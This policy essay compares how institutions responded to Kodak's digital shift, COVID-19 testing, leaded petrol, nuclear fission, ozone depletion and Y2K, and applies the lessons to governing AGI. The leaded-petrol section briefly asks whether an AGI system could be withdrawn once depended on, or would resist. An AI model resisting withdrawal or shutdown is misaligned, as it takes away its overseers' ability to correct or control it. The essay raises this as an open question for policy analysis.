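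Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that inertia probably affected some of Kodak's decisions but reject it as the whole explanation. Kodak's managers favoured products that combined film with digital technology, such as the Photo CD, which gave customers high-resolution scans of pictures taken on film. That resembles the routine rigidity of Gilbert's newspapers, which put the printed paper on a website. But the managers had an argument for keeping film. Four-fifths of the film cameras in use cost under $50 and took pictures that would have needed more than two million pixels to match, while the electronic cameras of the 1980s had fewer than 400,000. An earlier draft, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, adds luck to the causes. Kodak was unlucky to launch a range of home photo printers in 2007, the year that Apple launched the iPhone.

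Kodak spent most of the time between its digital camera prototype and a working business carrying out the change, but for much of that time it was waiting for a technology and a market that nobody could hurry. The case is weak evidence that organisations ignore warnings, and better evidence that an organisation can believe a warning, spend billions responding to it and still fail because the new technology doesn't earn enough to support what the old one paid for. A company that adopts AI early could have the same problem if its competitors can buy the same models.

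### COVID-19 testing in two countries

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and both authorised a first test on 4 February. By the end of that week, South Korean hospitals and private laboratories were testing patients, while most of America's public laboratories had no working test.

The American delay began at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which traditionally develops the first test for a new disease and sends kits to public laboratories. It started work in mid-January and shipped kits in February. Within days some laboratories reported that the kits were failing their checks, and the CDC had no working replacement until late February. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the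 laboratory in charge had no written procedures for developing a test kit and very few resources, and that nobody was properly overseeing the work as the emergency grew.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical tests, didn't notice either. It talks to the developers of a test and not to the laboratories that use it, and therefore assumed that testing was under way. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies* describes how the FDA learned from the press that something was wrong and asked the CDC, which "surprised FDA" on 21 February by saying that only seven public laboratories were using the test. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them. By the third week of March manufacturers and laboratories had more than 10 million tests, but the looser rules also allowed some poor tests.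 The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) records repeated policy changes between January and May.

American officials were not slow to notice the virus or take it seriously. The CDC began work on a test before the country had a confirmed case, and it had a viable kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, which would have counted as fast in an ordinary year. The delay came in carrying out the response, where one faulty product could set the country back a month because almost everything depended on it.

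South Korea had made similar mistakes in 2015, when a traveller brought home Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a more lethal coronavirus, and it spread through hospitals. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* reports 186 infections and 36 deaths, the worst outbreak outside the Middle East. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, describe how testing fell behind. The national disease agency did all the tests until 30 May, when 17 local government laboratories joined. Commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, around when the outbreak peaked. No test kit had official approval, so hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were reliable.

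The government then changed the rules. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the new power to two clauses that it added to the regulations on medical devices. In a public health emergency, the head of the disease agency can ask the drug safety ministry to let laboratories use a test kit that has not gone through the normal approval process. South Korea first used the power in 2016, for the Zika virus, and needed about 60 days to approve kits and bring private laboratories in. In 2020 the same steps took 10 days:

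1. On 28 January, with four confirmed cases in the country, the disease agency invited manufacturers to submit test kits.
2. On 29 January it published its own testing method, so that manufacturers could see what their kits had to match.
3. The agency and the national society of laboratory medicine compared the submitted kits with that method. The ministry authorised the first one on 4 February.
4. Meanwhile private hospitals and laboratories sent staff for training and took a proficiency test.
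5. On 7 February, 47 of them began testing. National capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

Eleven days later doctors identified the first case in a large outbreak at a church in Daegu, and on 20 February the country began testing about 9,000 of the church's members. It could test that many people only because it had expanded its testing capacity when it had four patients.

The United States had held an emergency power similar to South Korea's, but much broader, since 2004. Kim explains the different results by what each country feared when it wrote its law. Congress acted after the anthrax letters of 2001 and wanted to hand out drugs quickly after a terrorist attack. South Korea wrote its law after an outbreak in which undiagnosed patients had infected whole hospitals, so the law covered only tests. When vaccines arrived, the American system authorised them promptly and the South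 Korean one was late.

The legal power shortened South Korea's lag because officials had decided how private testing would work before the emergency. In 2015 they still had to settle whether private laboratories could test, which products they could use and who could authorise them. By 2020 they had settled these questions and practised the process on Zika. Having several manufacturers probably helped too, since one faulty kit would not have stopped testing everywhere. But the 10 days also depended on luck, because the COVID-19 test used the same laboratory technique as the Zika test and the country had companies that could make it. Park and colleagues expect a longer wait in a future outbreak with neither advantage.

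They also work for the agency whose performance they describe. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, written in the first months of the pandemic, reports that many experts thought the preparations after MERS inadequate, because the government had not built the planned specialist hospitals or made the disease agency independent of its ministry. Fast testing also does not fully explain the country's low early death toll. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a 2020 poll in which people followed health advice more closely than they had during MERS, and finds that the market for face masks had nearly tripled since 2015. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a power officials have already used can cut weeks from a response. One could also count the preparations after MERS as part of South Korea's response, which would then have taken five years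 and mostly happened before the virus existed.

### What the pandemic suggests about AI

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the pandemic was a bad sign for "slow takeoff", a scenario in which AI transforms the world gradually. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find slow takeoff reassuring because institutions would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, respond to warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

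Krakovna replied that institutions had all of these advantages against COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with earlier epidemics such as SARS but failed to adapt the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month after the warning from China to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did neither. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, which seemed prudent at the time, while calling for early action seemed like panic. She concluded that unless institutions improve, slow takeoff may not be much safer than fast takeoff.

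One critic objects that most governments acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be ample for AI if the important decisions are spread over several years. Infections that double every three days would double 20 times in two months, a million-fold increase. On the fastest of METR's estimates, AI time horizons double every 89 days, so they would grow by about 60 per cent in the same period. However, governments moved that fast because people were dying and hospitals were filling up. The critic conceded that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions, and without one a government works at its usual pace.

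Another critic thought that the pandemic resembled fast takeoff more than slow. The virus appeared suddenly, and at first only careful statistics could show that it was worse than flu. Under slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Defenders of the analogy replied that the pandemic was not sudden, because swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had come before it. Krakovna added that familiarity can mislead. If every home had a robot, some people would take the risks of AGI more seriously, but others would doubt them because their own robot seemed harmless.

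A further objection is that pandemics start by themselves, whereas an AI system becomes dangerous only if somebody builds and deploys it. The fair comparison would then be with how well governments prevented pandemics before 2020, not with how they coped with one. The objection seems right, but it relies on institutions acting before the harm, which Krakovna doubts they will do.

The South Korean record gives some support to both sides of this argument. It contradicts the most pessimistic reading, because an institution that had failed in 2015 learned quickly. Krakovna herself later noted that governments responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But South Korea learned from its own outbreak of a closely related disease, and the lesson carried over badly from tests to vaccines. Practising on today's AI systems will likewise prepare institutions for AGI only to the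 extent that AGI causes the same kinds of trouble.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that the additive would be a serious danger to public health, and in December the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, raised the matter with Pierre du Pont, whose companies were developing it. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

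*"A Gift of God"?* (1985), by David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, reconstructs what followed. General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the additive, under terms that later required the manufacturer to approve the results before publication. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens fell ill. New York City banned the product. In May 1925 its manufacturer, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales, and Cumming called a conference in Washington.

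The conference lasted a day. An Ethyl executive, Frank Howard, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save the country's oil. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anybody could make it safe. The physiologist Yandell Henderson expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government understood the danger. The participants handed the problem to a committee of experts, who had about seven months to study it.

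The committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom had used leaded petrol. It found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might produce hazards that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to keep investigating. Ethyl went back on sale that year, and the government did not continue the investigation.

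For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was funded by Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998), Jerome Nriagu describes the principle Kehoe defended, that industry could keep using lead until its critics proved harm. They had little chance of proving it while the industry funded nearly all the studies. Kehoe also held that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold. He had found lead in people with no exposure at work, even in a remote Mexican village. But the villagers were taking in lead from other sources, including their glazed pottery, so their lead levels did not show how much was natural.

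An outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, saw the mistake. He had built an unusually clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, and he kept finding lead everywhere outside it. In 1965 he estimated that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, and the agency won on appeal in 1976. Lead in petrol then fell steeply. The last big cut came in 1986, and lead was banned from petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Joseph Annest and colleagues found in 1983 that the average American's blood lead had dropped by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, in parallel with the fall in petrol lead. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

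The United States took 23 years to carry out its decision, partly because old cars stayed on the road, but the longest delay was the 47 years between the committee's report and the EPA's order. Inertia explains only a little of that delay, because companies with a great deal of money at stake shaped the evidence that officials saw and defended the product whenever anyone attacked it.

The timing of the phase-out also points to organised opposition. In 1970 General Motors decided to meet new pollution limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed petrol without it. The EPA issued its order three years later. This isn't conclusive, because Patterson's findings, new evidence of harm to children, a new Clean Air Act and the EPA itself all came in the same years. But without considering the companies' interests, it is hard to explain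 why so much changed within five years after 40 years of little change.

The Public Health Service comes closest to real inertia. In 1959 its advisers agreed to Ethyl's request to put more lead in petrol, but said they regretted that the service had never carried out the studies recommended in 1926. It had been nobody's job to do those studies, and Kehoe's laboratory made them look unnecessary, but no company had forbidden them.

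The 1926 committee is harder to blame. It gave reasons for its decision and stated the limits of its evidence, so its choice looks more like deliberate delay than inertia. Its mistake was to allow a slow-acting poison after a short study without making the permission depend on further results. If the licence had expired after five years unless new studies supported it, the industry, like its critics, would have needed the research.

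AI companies, like Ethyl, hold much of the evidence about their own products. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's progress. But AI companies talk about the dangers of what they make, while Ethyl spent decades telling the public that leaded petrol was safe.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

People remember these three cases because they ended badly, and cases selected that way can't show how often institutions respond late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions receive 100 credible warnings. They respond late to 60, and 20 of those end in disaster. They respond promptly to the other 40, and 2 of those end in disaster. Someone who studies only the 22 disasters will find a late response in 20 of them, or 91 per cent, and may conclude that institutions are nearly always late. The true figure is 60 per cent, and two-thirds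 of the late responses don't end in disaster.

Such a collection also leaves out warnings about threats that never materialized. If consumers had not adopted digital cameras, business schools might now teach Kodak's "10-year panic" as an example of chasing a fad. The swine flu vaccination of 1976 was a prompt response to a pandemic that never came, and people who want faster action on AI seldom mention it.

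The COVID-19 case is the most useful of the three because it compares two countries that started on the same day with the same virus, so the date of the warning can't explain the difference between them. But the pair isn't a random sample, since writers chose South Korea because it did well. A fairer test would start with a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, then count how many institutions responded in time. Individual cases can still show how delays happen, and one is enough to show that a country can lose a month to a faulty test kit despite having had an emergency power for 16 years.

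Each case also differs from AGI in important ways. Kodak's mistakes mainly hurt its own shareholders and staff, and it had about 25 years between the prototype and the fall in film sales. If an AI company or its regulator gets AGI wrong, the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision, and the lead time may be two or three years. When COVID-19 appeared, doctors already knew what a pandemic was, the virus was not a commercial product, and most arguments ended within weeks because people were dying. With AGI, experts still disagree about what the danger is, and companies earn large sums from the technology that may cause it.

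Leaded petrol resembles AI most in its politics and least in its physical nature. Lead is a single substance that a laboratory can measure in a drop of blood. When refineries stopped adding it, people's exposure fell within a few years, although the children it had already harmed did not recover. Governments could therefore still correct their mistake half a century late. Nobody knows whether they could withdraw an AGI system once companies, armies and other governments depended on it, or whether the system would resist.

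## When have institutions acted early, and why?

Institutions sometimes act before the harm arrives, or before a technology works. The United States committed to developing an atomic bomb in January 1942, before anyone had produced a nuclear chain reaction. In 1987 governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole over Antarctica. In the late 1990s companies and public bodies repaired their computers before the year 2000 could disrupt them. People cite these cases because they succeeded, which makes them as unrepresentative as the cases of Kodak and leaded petrol. But each one involved years of delay followed by a burst of action, so we can ask what changed.

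### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1942

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, heard the news in January 1939. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from the splitting atoms at Columbia University.

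Szilard's memoir *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) recounts an early argument with Enrico Fermi, who dismissed his worries as "Nuts". Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable in early 1939, but he and Szilard disagreed about how to act on it. Szilard thought they were both trying to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

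The American government was slow to take an interest. In March 1939 Fermi briefed the Navy, which asked only to be kept informed, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October. Ten days later a new Uranium Committee first met under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant, paid in February 1940, was $6,000. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran a chain-reaction experiment between June 1939 and April 1940.

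Szilard also describes a 1940 meeting where he and other physicists, just appointed by Briggs as technical advisers, discussed spending about half a million dollars. Briggs opened it by telling them that their group would be dissolved when the meeting ended. If the money produced nothing, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward to have spent it on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. Szilard says this halted the work for six months. He is the only witness quoted here, and he had reason to resent Briggs, but the story fits the earlier argument about blame, since Briggs was likely to be punished only for wasting the money and not for the country's failure to build a bomb.

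In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a new military research body. Columbia received a $40,000 contract, more than before but still small. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would matter in a war that the country might soon join. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) describes two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences that failed to persuade him. The first, in May 1941, predicted no bomb before 1945. The second, on 11 July, did not predict any immediate applications.

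The numbers the American reviewers had given Bush were mostly about reactors. For example, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* put the odds of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium at better than even, with a result possible within 18 months. The British had been studying a bomb. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Frisch and Peierls (1940), calculated in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare lighter form of the metal, would be enough for an explosion. They could not estimate the cost but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to check their findings.

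The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had worked from the physics to a budget and a date:

1. A bomb would need about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 and would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT.
2. A plant that separated 1 kg a day would supply about three bombs a month.
3. The plant would cost about £5 million.
4. The chemical company ICI, after consulting an engineer at another firm, estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

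Bush saw a draft of the British findings within days of the second disappointing American review. On 9 October he took the findings to Roosevelt, along with estimates of how much a project would cost and how long it would take. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production. Bush also asked the American reviewers to check the British physics.

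Their report, National Academy of Sciences (1941), shows how such an estimate worked. A lump of uranium explodes only if it is large enough that neutrons usually hit another atom before they escape. The critical radius is roughly

*R* = *k* √(ℓ<sub>t</sub> ℓ<sub>f</sub>)

where ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, ℓ<sub>f</sub> is the average distance before it causes a split, and *k* is a number close to 1 or 2 that depends on how many neutrons each split releases. Nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure ℓ<sub>f</sub>, and two plausible readings of the data differed by a factor of six. On one reading a bare sphere needed 26 kg, and on the other it needed 720 kg. A casing that reflected neutrons back would cut the mass to about an eighth. The reviewers therefore gave a range of 2 to 100 kg and added that the size within those limits was not of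 major importance.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium per bomb** | 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | About 64 kg, enriched, in the Hiroshima bomb |
| **First bomb** | Material by end of 1943 | Significant numbers in 3 or 4 years | July 1945 |
| **Cost** | £5 million for the plant | $50–100 million for the plant, about $30 million for the rest | About $2.2 billion for the whole project |

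The American reviewers' cost estimate was too low by a factor of between 17 and 28, though the final bill also covered several rival production methods and whole new towns. The MAUD Committee's predicted date for a bomb was a year and a half too early, and the discarded American estimate made in May 1941 was closer. The estimates mattered because they gave Bush and Roosevelt a specific proposal to decide on. Instead of a possible source of atomic energy, they could now consider a weapon that a known type of factory might deliver during the current war. Bush might have stayed unconvinced if the British had said 1945 and $2 billion.

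The war is a rival explanation. Roosevelt approved the plan on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and all the large spending came later. But Bush began strengthening the uranium programme when he read the MAUD draft, and Roosevelt authorised him to explore construction with the Army in October 1941, while the country was still at peace. The MAUD report probably explains why planning for a bomb began in 1941, and the war explains much of the project's later scale and speed. Gosling finds no single decision that created the project.

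In May 1942 the scientists could not tell which of the main methods of producing bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all of them at once. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days he secured a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had delayed acquiring. On 1 December, the day before Fermi produced the first chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December, at an estimated cost of $500 million.

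After Szilard heard about fission, it took 30 months to get a persuasive estimate and another 17 to get approval for the factories. Most of the delay therefore came from the time it took to convince people, even in a case remembered as a triumph of speed. Other governments' experience shows that an estimate was not enough. Britain had the best estimate but could not afford the factories while fighting for survival. Germany had discovered fission and had good reason to fear its enemies, but its government never settled on a coherent strategy.

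### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

A General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. These cheap, non-toxic chemicals cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine isn't used up in the reaction, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

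At this point nobody had observed any damage. DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Consumers reacted sooner, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other brands followed, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, also credits a clause in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 that required regulators to act even though the science was uncertain. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

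Then progress stopped. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the controls on CFCs to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1983 the academy had lowered its prediction to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem. DuPont ended its research on substitutes. The falling estimate helped to stop action on a real danger, whereas a quantified estimate had helped to start the American bomb programme.

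In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were to blame. But a "hole" frightened people in a way that a declining average had not. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, "even if it was not a scientific one".

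It also coincided with a change at DuPont. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, worked out what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. By September DuPont supported an international limit. A year later, on 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The treaty text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to:

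- hold their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998;
- ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty;
- reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels.

After each review, members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote if that majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision bound even those that had voted against it. The American committee on leaded petrol made no such provision in 1926, when it asked for further studies but did not make any action depend on their results. At the first review meeting, in London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They have since extended the controls so often that the review clause, in UNEP's *Article 6*, now covers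 ten additional articles.

### Did substitutes make the ozone treaty easy?

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that companies already had substitutes for CFCs to sell. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Falkner accepts that rules sometimes force companies to innovate, but he thinks explaining the outcome that way neglects companies' power over which technologies were available (*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005).

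DuPont also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. CFCs had earned poor margins since the aerosol ban, and the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers could afford that price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay it only if governments took the cheaper product off the market. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that a coalition of "the green and the greedy" was possible because some producers stood to gain more from regulation than others.

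Dugoua (2025) disputes that substitutes for CFCs were readily available in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*. In an earlier version of the paper, she compared chemicals that could replace CFCs with chemicals that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After the Montreal Protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. She argues that the first, modest cuts prompted research, which lowered the cost of deeper cuts.

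Both accounts can be right, because knowing which molecule might work is only an early step toward selling it. In 1987 nobody had built the large factories or adapted the world's refrigerators. Patent counts may exaggerate new knowledge, since a company has more reason to patent what it already knows once a market appears. But DuPont had stopped funding its own research when it saw no market, which supports Dugoua. In 1987 the remedy was close enough for companies to believe it would work, and the treaty gave them a reason to finish developing it.

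### The year 2000 problem

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate a pension, reject a valid credit card or shut down. The fault, the remedy and the date were all known in advance, so this was the easiest of the three problems to plan for.

Even so, most of the work came late. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives an official estimate that American organisations would spend $114 billion on repairs between 1995 and 2001, more than half of it in 1998 and 1999. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge, but John Koskinen did not take that job until 1998. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January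 2000 because "the data simply does not exist". National emergency planning was just beginning, ten months before a deadline known far in advance.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists late Medicare payments, some double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite. The committee estimated the Y2K spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. According to Slate, however, the public remembers the effort as an overreaction, and nobody has properly investigated whether the money was well spent.

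The sceptics' best evidence is that many other countries prepared late or did little to prepare, yet had few problems, which the committee admitted was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that these countries may have depended less on computers than people assumed, that they copied repairs others had already worked out, and that some set their clocks back. It also found that far fewer chips built into machinery were faulty than predicted. Experts had expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent.

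Stephen Horn, who led the House of Representatives' inquiry, defended the Y2K spending on different grounds. He argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that listed companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. This argument is weak because a company whose systems failed after its competitors had fixed theirs could expect lawsuits, while no director would lose a job for spending as much as everyone else. Scharfstein and Stein's account of herding predicts overspending in these conditions.

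The software repairs were probably largely necessary, and organisations probably spent too much on checking chips. Nobody can say by how much, because the repairs prevented anyone from seeing what would have happened without them. Any successful early action on AGI would leave the same doubt about how much of it was needed.

### Five features compared

| | Atomic bomb | Ozone layer | Year 2000 | AGI |
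|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | The war, with no known end date | None until the treaty set some | 1 January 2000 | Company targets, which can move |
| **Quantified estimate** | From July 1941 | Yes, but it fell before the hole appeared | Of repair costs, not of the damage | Of performance on tasks, not of when harm begins |
| **Named owner** | Briggs, then Bush and Groves | No single person | Koskinen, from 1998 | Nobody internationally; national arrangements differ |
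| **Affordable remedy** | For the United States, not for Britain | Close, if governments created a market | Yes | Only for parts of the problem |
| **Cost of delay to the institution** | Fear of a German bomb | Threat of strict American rules | Failed systems and lawsuits | Losing ground to rivals |

A feature that was already present during a delay cannot by itself explain why the delay ended. The uranium programme had an owner, Briggs, from 1939, but he had little money and did not want to risk a Congressional inquiry. Groves had the president's support and a budget, so an owner's powers seem to matter more than simply having an owner. The Y2K fault had a deadline from the beginning, and organisations still left most of the work until the last two years. American scientists feared a German bomb long before the government spent much money on one.

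A different change came just before action in each case. Before the atomic bomb project, it was a physics-based estimate of what a bomb would cost. Before the ozone rules, it was a shocking observation and a large company's discovery that it could profit from regulation. For the year 2000 computer problem, it was the approaching date. An affordable remedy is the only feature that looks close to necessary, because Britain had almost everything else in 1941 and could not go ahead with the bomb alone. Kodak's managers similarly had a ten-year estimate and strong competitors, but no digital business that could replace the profits from film.

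Three cases are thin evidence, because five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and the cases cover at most three. Some of the entries in the table are also debatable. A historian could count the war as a deadline or a rival, and the head of the United Nations Environment Programme as the owner of the ozone problem. The cases share other things that might matter just as much. All of them depended heavily on the American government and American companies, which were unusually rich and had the engineers to do the work.

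Most of these features are weakest for AGI. A company can postpone its own target, and a government that doubts OpenAI's March 2028 date loses nothing if the company misses it. An agency would have a firmer deadline if it set its own date for a decision instead of waiting for the company's.

The lack of a useful estimate is harder to fix. The MAUD Committee knew that there was a critical mass and which measurements would determine it. METR's time horizons are measurements too, but nobody knows which length of task would be critical. The closest equivalent is the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues derived, beyond which AI progress would accelerate by itself, like a chain reaction. Their calibration of it is far less certain than the physics of 1941, and a labour ministry or a cybersecurity agency could not work out what to buy just from knowing that the threshold had been crossed. But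 the American reviewers' estimate of the critical mass ranged over a factor of 50 and was still good enough to act on. A government could commission an equally rough estimate for AGI, covering which abilities would change its work, how much it would cost to prepare and how long preparing would take.

Most governments can afford some partial remedies, such as independent testing. But the most dangerous part of the problem has no equivalent of HFC-134a or a corrected line of code, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. The ozone case suggests that modest early rules can help produce a remedy, although chemists in 1987 already had promising replacement chemicals.

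Fission is the closest precedent for AGI, and the most worrying, because AI developers and governments already have strong rivals. Szilard first tried to prevent a race by asking physicists in America, Britain and France in February 1939 to keep their neutron results secret, but the attempt collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published. When the American government finally took the possibility of a bomb seriously, it built one as fast as it could. A government that comes to see AGI as a near-term engineering problem may also build it as fast as it can.

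## How quickly have governments responded to advanced AI?

By June 2026, most governments that had responded to advanced AI had tried to write rules for the companies that build it, but few had finished. California had a law in force on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The European Union had imposed duties on companies that make such models but could not yet fine them. Britain had promised a law but had not introduced one, and the United States Congress had not passed one.

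The table measures each response from its first formal step, such as the introduction of a bill. Governments had some warning before that step, so they took longer to respond than the table shows.

| Response | First formal step | Took effect | Time | Binds AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | Yes |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 6 months | No |
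| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | January 2026 | 23 months | Yes |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | Yes |
| EU power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | Yes |
| UK law on frontier models | June 2024, a manifesto promise | No bill by September 2026 | 27 months so far | |

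The two quickest responses avoided the usual obstacles because the British institute required nothing of AI companies and China's rules came from a one-party state. The Chinese rules also deal mainly with what chatbots may tell the public, a small part of the problem AGI would pose.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The EU's AI Act is the easiest response to measure because every stage produced a dated document. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021, after a White Paper in 2020 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, and the European Parliament then each had to agree on a version, negotiate a common text and vote on it. The table takes its dates from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*, except the entry into force, which comes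 from Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Ministers agree on their version | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
| Parliament agrees on its version | 14 June 2023 | 190 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 178 |
| Ministers give final approval | 21 May 2024 | 164 |
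| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 72 |
| Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 731 |
| **Total** | | **1,929** |

The longest wait came after the Act was agreed. Legislators had written in a two-year delay to give companies and the Commission time to prepare, and it accounts for 38 per cent of the total wait.

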